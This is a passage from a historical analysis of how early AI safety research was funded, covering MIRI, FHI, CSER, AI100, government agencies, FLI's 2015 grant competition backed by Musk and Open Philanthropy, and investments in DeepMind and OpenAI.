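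Donors seem to have had little direct influence over what the institute studied. The AI Impacts money was only 5% of contributions in 2015, and the five targets were mainly about team size. The best account of how MIRI chose its problems is in an email to Epstein from the 2016 contacts, *What MIRI does, and why* (Yudkowsky, 2016). Yudkowsky wrote that the institute looked for any piece of the problem about which it could say something "interesting, non-obvious, and discussable". He thought most of the hard problems would not appear in the AI systems of the time, and that if they did, "other people would provide funding to work on them".

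Private gifts suited this approach because supporters who already accepted the argument did not need to see results in existing systems. Private funding also brought little outside scrutiny. MIRI's list of contributors includes Evans, its chairman; Soares, its director; Patrick LaVictoire, whom it hired as a researcher in 2015; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI. People this close to the work could understand it better than most donors but were less likely to question its basic direction. MIRI was considering an independent review of its research by the summer of 2015, and the review was still under way a year later.

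Having many small donors didn't make MIRI's income secure either. In October 2016, with twelve days left in that year's appeal, it had raised $257,000 towards a basic target of $750,000. The Open Philanthropy Project had recently given it $500,000, and in a follow-up email Yudkowsky (2016) worried that some regular donors had heard about the grant and decided MIRI needed less from them.

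## University institutes and government money

MIRI depended on what its donors chose to give each year, while the university groups depended mostly on fixed-term grants. Nearly all of the money came from wealthy individuals, charitable foundations and one insurance company, and very little came from governments.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began with money from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had become a futurist. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats an institute legend that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for Oxford's biggest donors. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then, and a small part of this paid for a few FHI researchers for three years. The money reached them through a new body now called the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg lists FHI's main sources of income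 before 2016:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million |

Sandberg puts the shares at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Much of the Martin School's share presumably came from Martin's gift rather than from the university's own money. The percentages leave out separate research grants, such as the European Union's funding for the early project on human enhancement.

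The best description of FHI's finances in this period is Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, an interview with the institute's manager. FHI had spent about £700,000 (roughly $1.15 million) in the year before the interview, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. More than 80% of the money came from two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, and FHI had no guaranteed grants after that. The two projects were almost certainly the Martin School's technology programme and the Amlin project.

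Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were putting the whole industry at risk by relying on the same few catastrophe models. FHI studied the problem and produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute.

The Amlin money casts doubt on Farquhar's estimate that FHI spent $0.80 million on AI safety in 2014. Spread over three or four years, £0.9 million is £225,000 to £300,000 a year, or 32% to 43% of FHI's budget. The remaining $660,000 to $780,000 had to cover other subjects as well as AI safety, including the technology programme's work that produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. Unless FHI's budget grew a good deal in 2014, Farquhar's figure is too high, and so is the total of $1.75 million for the field.

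Private gifts were a small part of the budget but gave researchers the most freedom. Alexander Tamas paid for Daniel Dewey's fellowship. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Dewey and Bostrom could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while the other researchers faced "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders. FHI had only about £100,000 in reserves and unrestricted funds, and had recently used some of its reserves to pay two researchers between grants.

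FHI also missed out on some good researchers because it was short of money. About eighteen months before the interview, it advertised a job and found four people it wanted, but it could afford only one. It hired another a year later, and a third went to a different project. Beckstead, who worked at FHI by the time of the interview, thought he might have been one of those it couldn't hire. He acknowledged that his job might lead him to ask FHI easy questions, though most of his questions were factual.

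In August 2015 the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, awarded Bostrom €2 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). This was FHI's largest public grant of the period. The project was meant to find something better than the precautionary principle, which calls for caution until scientists have resolved the uncertainty about a danger. Bostrom pointed out that the research needed to resolve that uncertainty can be dangerous, as with experiments in altering the climate. The project would also use voting theory to weigh competing moral views, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

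AI was one of the project's three case studies, alongside climate engineering and biotechnology that could be used for both good and harm. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021, lists a paper by Bostrom on policy for superintelligent AI and a long report by Eric Drexler on how advanced AI might develop. By then the researchers had replaced climate engineering with a case study on information that is dangerous to spread. The grant supported a fair amount of AI risk research, but hardly any of the money can have paid for work in 2015.

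The FLI competition brought FHI's researchers another $1.8 million that year, mostly through the $1.5 million award for the new strategy centre. Together with the ERC grant, this was several times FHI's annual budget. But most of the institute's income came from academic grants, which Open Philanthropy described in 2017 as "lumpy and hard to predict". FHI planned to put £1 million of its 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy into its reserves.

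### The Cambridge centres

CSER took much longer to raise enough money to start its research. Jaan Tallinn gave it £60,000 in seed funding. CSER then announced gifts from Matt Wage, an effective altruist who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who managed an investment group in New York. By April 2014 the centre had received £24,000 beyond Tallinn's gift and had been promised £50,000 a year for three years. The promised money was £20,000 a year less than CSER needed to employ one postdoctoral researcher.

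The centre had tried to get public money first. In January 2013 CSER and FHI asked the ERC to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The proposal passed two rounds but failed in the last. Posting on a forum as Sean_o_h, Ó hÉigeartaigh described a failed application, apparently this one, as "always a long shot". The applicants had asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline.

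Two years later the ERC accepted Bostrom's proposal, which dealt with some of the same dangers. It probably helped that this project was smaller and started from the precautionary principle, which academics already studied. Reviewers would have found it harder to compare a new science of existential risk with work they knew.

CSER eventually got its main research grant from a private foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the amount as $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh had estimated that about this much would pay for a director, four postdocs and half an administrator for three years. The project was about dangerous technologies in general, and the foundation's description mentions AI and biotechnology as examples. If CSER spent the money evenly, it spent about $229,000 in 2015, and only part of that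 went to AI. Farquhar's omission of CSER therefore makes little difference to his total for the year.

A much larger grant followed in December 2015, when the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave Cambridge £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to the University of Cambridge (2015), and staff at CSER developed the winning proposal. Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani were to lead the centre, with Bostrom in Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

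Leverhulme's grant was 50% larger than Musk's pledge to FLI, but it had a different purpose. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the long-term safe development of AI would be at the core of the centre's work. Its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk, and would include autonomous weapons, different kinds of intelligence and other questions. The grant would pay for about ten postdocs. He expected most of the research jobs to begin in April 2017, so the grant adds nothing to spending in 2015, but would add a lot to a total based on awards. He thought ten years of funding would help make AI risk a subject in which talented people could expect lasting careers.

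### The Stanford study

Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary Horvitz, paid for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists, which gave it a more secure future than any other group in the field. GiveWell's 2015 table had no budget figure for it. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor who had studied with Horvitz, thought a university was the best home for such a long project. He reasoned that nobody could know what AI would mean in 50 or 70 years, but Stanford would probably still exist (Future Timeline, 2014).

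Only a small part of the study concerned loss of control. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) counted 18 example topics in the founding paper and judged that two of them amounted to the problem of controlling a superintelligence. MIRI had not heard when anyone funded through the programme would work on those two. The study, now known as AI100, has mainly produced reports by expert panels, and it still returns to the same standing questions every five years. Such reports can show whether expert opinion is changing, but producing them does not fund a researcher to spend years on a technical problem. Counting the whole endowment as AI risk funding would therefore be a mistake, even if its size were known.

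### Public funders and their constraints

In a 2016 post for the Open Philanthropy Project, Holden Karnofsky wrote that some government funders were interested in potential risks from advanced AI but "appear to operate under heavy constraints". He did not explain the constraints, but the most important was probably that programme managers, who run the agencies' funding programmes, have to justify each project by the agency's mission. At a defence agency, they have to show a military use. At a science agency, they usually rely on reviewers from established fields, who may not know how to judge work outside those fields. Sandberg recalls that academic funders preferred research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear discipline, and that FHI at first had none of these.

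Officials also have to be able to defend their decisions. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom described asking a funding agency's representative whether long application forms led to better choices. The representative replied that agencies used the forms to protect themselves from criticism, since they could point to a rigorous process if someone attacked a grant. Even an official who took AI risk seriously would have had trouble defending research on machines that might not exist for decades. Bostrom expected research with near-term uses to get funding anyway, and thought that stranger problems, which would arise only with human-level AI or beyond, were more likely to be neglected.

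The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for work that sounds close to AI risk research. In 2014 it announced $7.5 million over five years for researchers at Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to study moral reasoning in robots. In one of their examples, a robot carrying urgent medical supplies comes across a wounded marine and has to decide whether to stop. The project aimed to make military robots behave acceptably in such situations, and loss of control over far more capable systems was not its main concern. Its funding averaged $1.5 million a year, nearly as much as Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2014. A broad count that included half of that amount would raise the 2014 total by more than 40%.

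IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny, who became its director in 2015, had earlier worked at FHI. But IARPA's best-known project of those years was a forecasting tournament meant to improve intelligence analysis, in which thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events. The methods could also help people forecast progress in AI, but that would be an indirect benefit.

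Britain's research councils offered FHI only small amounts. In April 2014 FHI was waiting for a decision on a joint application to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which would have paid part of Sandberg's salary and half of a postdoc's for a year. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of British computer science, supported work on making autonomous systems reliable. One project it funded, Verifiable Autonomy, began in 2014 and developed ways to check the decisions of robots and other autonomous machines against formal rules. These methods could be useful for more advanced AI too, but their immediate purpose was to make existing kinds of machines safe enough to use.

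The clearest case of people in the field influencing a public agency involves the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the NSF official Hector Munoz-Avila contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's own call for research proposals in an NSF call on "Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems", part of the existing Robust Intelligence programme. As its title suggests, the NSF call was about systems that can check their own performance, which matters for both present-day AI and catastrophic risk.

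Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over such calls than it had expected, which suggests that the NSF accepted at least some of the wording. It did not know whether FLI's grant competition had contributed to Munoz-Avila's approach. If the wording led even a few established researchers to take up new problems, it was a very efficient way to influence research, since it took only some of Russell's time. But researchers can describe their existing work in the terms a funder wants. Bostrom had warned in 2015 that "rebranding" long-standing research as AI safety would be less useful than bringing in new people who knew the literature.

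The link between the field and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the US military, is much weaker. In 2016 DARPA announced a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence", or systems whose decisions people can understand. Open Philanthropy thought the programme might be related to the interest and press around FLI's competition, but had no specific information about a causal connection. DARPA also had its own good reason to fund this work, since soldiers and analysts are unlikely to trust recommendations they cannot understand. The programme may well have produced knowledge useful for reducing AI risk, but it is poor evidence that donors influenced government spending.

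### The benefits and costs of a university

A university post made it easier for researchers to be taken seriously. By 2014 FHI's researchers were advising governments, and their report on unprecedented technological risks had circulated within the British government. CSER's founders prioritized building political and academic connections because they wanted their research to affect policy. Universities could also apply for grants that a small American nonprofit had little chance of getting. Even with an excellent proposal, MIRI could hardly have won €2 million from the ERC or £10 million from Leverhulme.

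University research was also cheaper. FHI's whole budget was about £78,000 (some $130,000) for each of its nine researchers, less than half what MIRI spent per researcher in 2015. Oxford charged for infrastructure and office rent but usually waived the full charge for overheads when a donor paid for the post. A researcher on a research council grant therefore cost considerably more than one funded by a private gift.

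The main drawback of academic funding in the early years was that researchers spent time on subjects they thought less important. Sandberg quotes a forum commenter from FHI who explained that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots" because it lacked private money. The commenter worried that private donors would then see the less relevant work and decide not to give. FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg thinks a fair amount of this research may have served mainly to fulfil grants. MIRI's staff could ignore these demands, although they also had less reason to explain their work to other academics.

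Oxford's rules also restricted whom FHI could hire. Appointment panels included outside faculty members, so candidates had to produce work that those members could recognise as academic. Senior researchers from subjects other than philosophy were almost impossible to appoint. FHI's staff did not have to teach, and Ough describes how Bostrom tried to protect them from most ordinary academic duties. This gave them unusual freedom for university researchers but also meant they had little to do with the Philosophy Faculty that housed them.

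The relationship eventually broke down. FHI's staff complained that the faculty's bureaucracy was suffocating them, and once counted 308 emails needed to access a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI, later wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg accepts part of the blame, saying FHI had not put enough effort into university politics. The faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. It had received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, but the faculty's limits on hiring prevented it from spending a large part of the money.

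## Elon Musk's gift and the 2015 grant competition

CSER waited almost three years for its main research grant, while FLI made 37 awards less than six months after a donor promised the money. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

### The pledge and the call for proposals

Elon Musk announced the $10 million gift on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published its open letter. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The letter probably affected the timing of the gift more than the decision to give, because Musk had already spoken in the Puerto Rico conference's session on an intelligence explosion and was an adviser to CSER (CSER, 2015).

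The $10 million can't have come from Musk's own foundation that year. According to Quartz, the foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015, or about $6.9 million in total, and its assets had dropped to $57,000 in 2015. FLI instead worked through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that makes grants from such a fund on the advice of whoever directs it. FLI ran the competition and recommended the winners to the fund.

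The Future of Life Institute published its call for proposals on 22 January. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), about $6 million would go to this first round, and later rounds would focus on the areas that had proved most successful. Small teams could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, lasting up to three years. Larger groups could apply for up to $1.5 million to set up a centre for AI policy and forecasting.

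Every project had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not simply more capable. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015), Vanian reported that Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, compared the difference to that between two engineers at a nuclear power plant, one who makes the reactor more efficient and one who makes sure it doesn't blow up. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, but it accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be important first steps.

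FLI also wanted to fund research that other funders would not. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, DARPA or a corporate laboratory, and it refused to fund relabelled versions of existing work.

### Two rounds of review

Applicants had 38 days to submit a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. About 300 applied and requested a total of $105 million, an average of $350,000 each and more than 17 times the money available.

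Outside reviewers, mostly professors of AI, law and economics, screened the summaries, and FLI then invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. A panel made the final choices in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the projects would start on 1 September, and the longest would run until August 2018. About one in eight applicants won a grant, and the winners received around 6% of the total amount requested by all applicants.

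The number of applications is good evidence that academics would consider the subject if funded, but weaker evidence that the field had $105 million worth of good projects. FLI polled its reviewers to estimate how many first-round proposals were of high quality. GiveWell's staff read the proposals and thought they were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate implied. FLI had a reason to be optimistic because it hoped the Open Philanthropy Project would add money to the round. However, it shared every proposal and the panel's written reports, so the Open Philanthropy Project could check the estimate.

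### The 37 awards

FLI has published several totals for the round. It announced "about $7 million" in July in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and later reported $7.1 million. A more recent page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, has $6.5 million. The $6.7 million of itemised grants in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* breaks down as follows:

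| | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
| Oxford–Cambridge centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| **Total** | **37** | **$6,704,830** | |

The $7.1 million figure may be the amount available for the round, since Musk's $6 million and the Open Philanthropy Project's $1,186,000 add up to just under $7.2 million. The $6.5 million figure could be what FLI finally paid, because it reviewed the grants every year and could reduce them.

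Project grants were typically small, with a median of about $130,000 and an average of about $149,000, usually for two or three years of work. Ten of the 32 projects received less than $100,000, the bottom of the range FLI had advertised. The smallest grant, $20,000, went to Kaj Sotala for a study of how AI systems might learn human values by forming concepts as people do.

The two largest project grants went to Stuart Russell ($342,727) and Francesca Rossi ($275,000), who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. They were also among the best-qualified applicants. Rossi was president of the main international AI conference organisation, and Russell had written much of the early argument for this kind of research. But FLI kept its external reviewers anonymous, as scientific funders usually do, so outsiders can't check how independent they were of its advisers.

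Russell's team used part of its grant to develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what people want from what they do. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine therefore has a reason to keep learning about those preferences, and the person has a reason to teach it.

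Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness in these methods. Most of them assume that people act in the best way to get what they want. A program built on this assumption would infer that someone who puts off an essay until midnight enjoys writing at midnight. Evans and two colleagues built models that allow for procrastination, ignorance and inconsistency, so that a program can infer people's preferences even when they make mistakes.

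Tom Dietterich received $200,000 for a project at Oregon State University on how a system could recognise situations its designers had not anticipated, avoid unsafe actions and ask a person for help. Paul Christiano received $50,000 at Berkeley to study machines that act as a human overseer would have told them to, without asking the overseer each time. Such a machine may predict the overseer's answer wrongly, or face a question too complicated for the overseer to judge.

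The $1.5 million centre was a joint project of FHI and CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI. That about $500,000 a year could do this shows how small the field was. One of the papers FLI credits to the grant, by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, describes how to train a system so that it doesn't learn to resist people interrupting it.

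Conferences and education received about half the share that FLI had expected. Wendell Wallach of Yale got $180,000 for workshops, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University got $69,000 for a meeting on automation and jobs. The other two grants, totalling about $200,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and to a summer programme it ran.

### Paying out the money

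FLI paid the teams the first $2.6 million in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), it spent a total of $2.6 million in 2016, 84% of it on research projects. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists total spending of $2 million for 2017, with 61% going to research projects. The teams had therefore received about $6 million by the end of 2017, which left up to $0.7 million for the last year of the longer projects.

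FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, but its tax filings on ProPublica show only $1.7 million of expenses. The donor-advised fund was a separate charity, so it probably paid some of the teams directly. The two sources agree fairly closely for 2016 and 2017.

In July 2018 FLI awarded another $2 million of Musk's pledge to ten projects, this time on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can (Conn 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). Excluding the Open Philanthropy Project's share of the 2015 round, the two rounds used about $7.5 million of Musk's $10 million. The other $2.5 million is in neither list of awards, which is another reason not to treat the pledge as a measure of research.

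### How the rules shaped the research

Musk's money came with the condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward to fund. If the panel chose three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $0.5 million, it would spend the full $2 million in the first year but only $1.5 million in each of the next two, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unspent. The panel could avoid this only by turning down short projects, stretching them out or finding money without the same condition.

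FLI also paid its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned that a committee would review each team's progress every year and would probably end some grants and increase others. This let FLI move money to the most successful work, but grantees found it harder to plan. For example, a professor taking on a doctoral student needs to know there will be money for the student's later years.

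FLI capped overheads, the charge that universities add for buildings and administration, at 15%. If a university calculates the charge on the direct cost of the research, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for the work itself. A funder paying a university's normal rate of 50% would have to give about $326,000 for the same research. The cap let FLI's money fund more research, but universities had to accept lower overheads than usual. GiveWell reported that some applicants didn't know when, or whether, to negotiate overheads with their institutions.

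The advice on budgets probably did more harm. After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a significantly higher rate still for $100,000 projects. It urged them to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. The finalists had applied under a call that advertised grants of up to $500,000, and they now had to write a proposal of up to 15 pages for a sum that might not pay for one student.

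Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. GiveWell thought that the budget advice might have contributed, and that it might partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the most active area of AI at the time. But its staff never asked these applicants why they had withdrawn. They did speak to several others who were considering withdrawing because of the budgets, all of whom stayed in. The advice seems to have discouraged some applicants, but it is not known to have caused the loss of any particular project.

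At the average request of $350,000, the money for research projects would have supported about 14 teams instead of 32. Small grants were arguably better if FLI mainly wanted to introduce many researchers to the subject, but getting established machine learning groups to change what they worked on required offering enough to pay for at least one full-time researcher. Two years later, Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many of the three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a graduate student to cost.

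### The Open Philanthropy Project joins

The Open Philanthropy Project followed the competition from the start because it wanted a new academic field to begin well. It worried that rejecting good proposals would discourage talented people from working on AI safety again. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, and they concluded that $6 million was too little. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting in June and concentrated on the proposals that their money would affect. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

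Offering money also gave the organisation more influence over the competition. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. Lempel relayed applicants' complaints and helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year rule.

Open Philanthropy took the success of the four proposals as a sign that Amodei had made good choices. This is only weak evidence, since a reviewer who supported a proposal in March could still support it in June. Open Philanthropy's staff also had the impression from the panel's meetings that Amodei's contributions were valuable, but they couldn't say how much the four projects were likely to achieve.

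GiveWell disclosed many personal ties between its staff and the people involved. Dewey, one of GiveWell's main contacts at FLI, was a research fellow at FHI, which shared the largest award. He was also a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision on the grant. Beckstead was a research associate at FHI and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two proposals. MIRI also submitted two, and its director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project.

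The ties mattered most for borderline proposals, where a friend's good opinion could decide the result. The Open Philanthropy Project looked most closely at these proposals. GiveWell did not identify them, so readers who know about the ties cannot tell whether those ties affected any decision.

### What the extra money changed

About eight of the 37 projects were below the line for funding when the Open Philanthropy Project decided to give $1,186,000. If its grant was responsible for all eight, they cost about $148,000 each, almost exactly the average for a project.

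But the panel might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving other teams less. If it would have funded four of them this way, the extra money bought four more projects and larger budgets for the rest. The amount of research might be similar, but four extra teams would have joined the field instead of eight. The larger budgets would still have been useful, because many finalists had already cut their plans to very little.

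Because Musk's gift had a yearly limit, the Open Philanthropy Project's $1,186,000 could increase total grants by more than that amount. It didn't have to follow the same schedule, so it could pay for short projects while Musk's money paid for long ones, and less of the $6 million he had made available for the round would go unused. The itemised awards suggest that this mostly worked, since without the Open Philanthropy Project's contribution they come to about $5.5 million, or 92% of the $6 million.

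GiveWell also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects could have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most could. Even in those cases, FLI's grant would have had some effect, because the other funder could have given its money to someone else. But that money would probably have gone to ordinary computer science, so the gain for AI risk reduction would have been small.

Separately, Open Philanthropy's staff believed, without being certain, that the four successful proposals would have been eliminated in the first round without Amodei's support. They did not say how many of the four were also among the eight below the line. The organisation may therefore have made the difference for as many as 12 projects, or for only a few if the panel would have funded most of the eight anyway.

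By 2017 Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's part in the competition had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time. Six of the eight projects had gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. Musk deserves most of the credit for the competition's wider benefits, such as making the subject more respectable. Open Philanthropy thought its money had added only a little to these, because FLI would have held the competition anyway.

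### The 2017 assessment

Open Philanthropy published its review of the whole round in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. Dewey, by then its program officer for AI risk, judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that the organisation might have funded them itself. These 13 projects are about a third of the total.

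Open Philanthropy's staff were less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects. They thought some of these would probably have happened anyway and doubted they would have funded any of them directly. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who, in their view, were "somewhat likely" to have done similar work without FLI. MIRI's two grants, worth about $299,000, are plausible examples, since its donors were already paying for the same kind of research. Open Philanthropy thought well of the two grants connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, and later supported both recipients. Even if none of these groups overlap, it did not comment specifically on at least eight of the 37 projects.

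Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements. It also left out most project names to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't compare its opinions with the research. Dewey had helped run the competition and Lempel had managed the grant, so both were partly judging their own work. But they also reported that many of the awards had probably changed little, which makes their favourable judgements more believable.

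Open Philanthropy also repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop figure includes every event that grantees "organized and/or participated in". According to FLI's breakdown, the grants funded 15 of these workshops. The rest were mostly meetings that the researchers attended and might have attended with other funding.

The paper count is also imprecise. FLI's list for 2016 has 42 entries, some of which are working papers, preprints or technical reports that had not been peer reviewed. The entries come from only 18 named grantees, so about half the teams had nothing on the list. Some papers also appeared very soon after the grants began. André Platzer's group presented one at a conference in January 2016, less than five months into the grant period, and had probably done much of the work before the funding started.

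FLI reported another 33 papers for 2017, which would bring the total to 76. But in July 2018 its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna still said the round had supported "over 40 papers". She may have been using the older figure.

Even an exact count of papers would not measure how much the research had reduced risk. The *2017 AI Risk Literature Review*, which compared organisations for donors, noted that nobody can measure the change in risk directly and that the field has no standard unit like the years of life saved that health charities can use. One paper that gives other researchers a useful new problem may be worth more than forty that nobody follows up.

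The competition was meant to build a field, so whether researchers kept working on the subject and brought in others matters more. By 2017 there was a little evidence that they had. Jacob Steinhardt, whose summer programme had received one of the education grants, used FLI money to hold a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field grow. Two of the original winners, Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, received grants again in 2018.

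## Company money: DeepMind and the OpenAI pledge

Musk's gift to FLI paid only for research on making AI more robust or beneficial, but Musk, Thiel and Tallinn also backed companies that were trying to build the most capable AI they could. Whether to include this money affects a total for the field more than any other choice. Counting the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged in December 2015 would make the $5.6 million recount for that year about 180 times larger, while counting only what they had paid by the end of that month would leave it unchanged.

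### The DeepMind investments

Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, first mentioned DeepMind in public at MIRI's Singularity Summit in August 2010. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel went on to provide £1.4 million (about $2.2 million) of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised. His contribution was larger than the Thiel Foundation's lifetime gifts to MIRI.

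Thiel does not seem to have invested to reduce risk. At the 2009 Summit he had said that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, an explosion of machine intelligence, taking too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. These views fit his later complaint that MIRI had stopped pushing AI forward.

The investment was also profitable. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, and Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. If Thiel earned that on the full £1.4 million, he made about £70 million, enough to fund the whole field at its 2014 level for more than sixty years. Donors to MIRI got no money back, so adding Thiel's stake to a total of donations would be misleading even if he had been worried about risk.

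Jaan Tallinn invested in AI startups because of the risk from AI. He was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He told the interviewer that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn't care".

This reasoning works best when a company could have raised the money anyway. A worried investor then replaces an indifferent one, and the company has no more to spend than it otherwise would. If the company could not have found the money elsewhere, the investment speeds up its work.

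Tallinn's stake probably fits the first case. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he did not take part in the first funding round. His investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth around $6 million at Google's price. DeepMind could very likely have found someone else to buy that 1%. Such a small share gave him little power, and any influence he had on safety more likely came from his board seat. Thiel provided 70% of DeepMind's first money, when it had little to show investors, so his investment is much more likely to have sped the company up.

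### What Google agreed to

Before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Hodson learned about it from an anonymous source. He writes that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if the company ever built any. Another source told him that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.

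The board's membership made it better able to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect the public from DeepMind. Outsiders also had no way to judge the board's work. The public learned of the board only through a leak, according to a Guardian article reproduced by the Oxford Martin School. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who was on the board or whether it had met.

The agreement may still have been valuable, because if DeepMind had built AGI, control over it could have mattered more than any number of research papers. It is unclear how much credit the investors deserve, since in Hodson's account it was Hassabis who spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. The agreement was about who would control a future technology, so it adds nothing to the total spent on research.

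### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI began as a nonprofit co-chaired by Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator. In its launch statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) named nine backers: Altman, Musk, Thiel, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. Together they had "committed $1 billion", but OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

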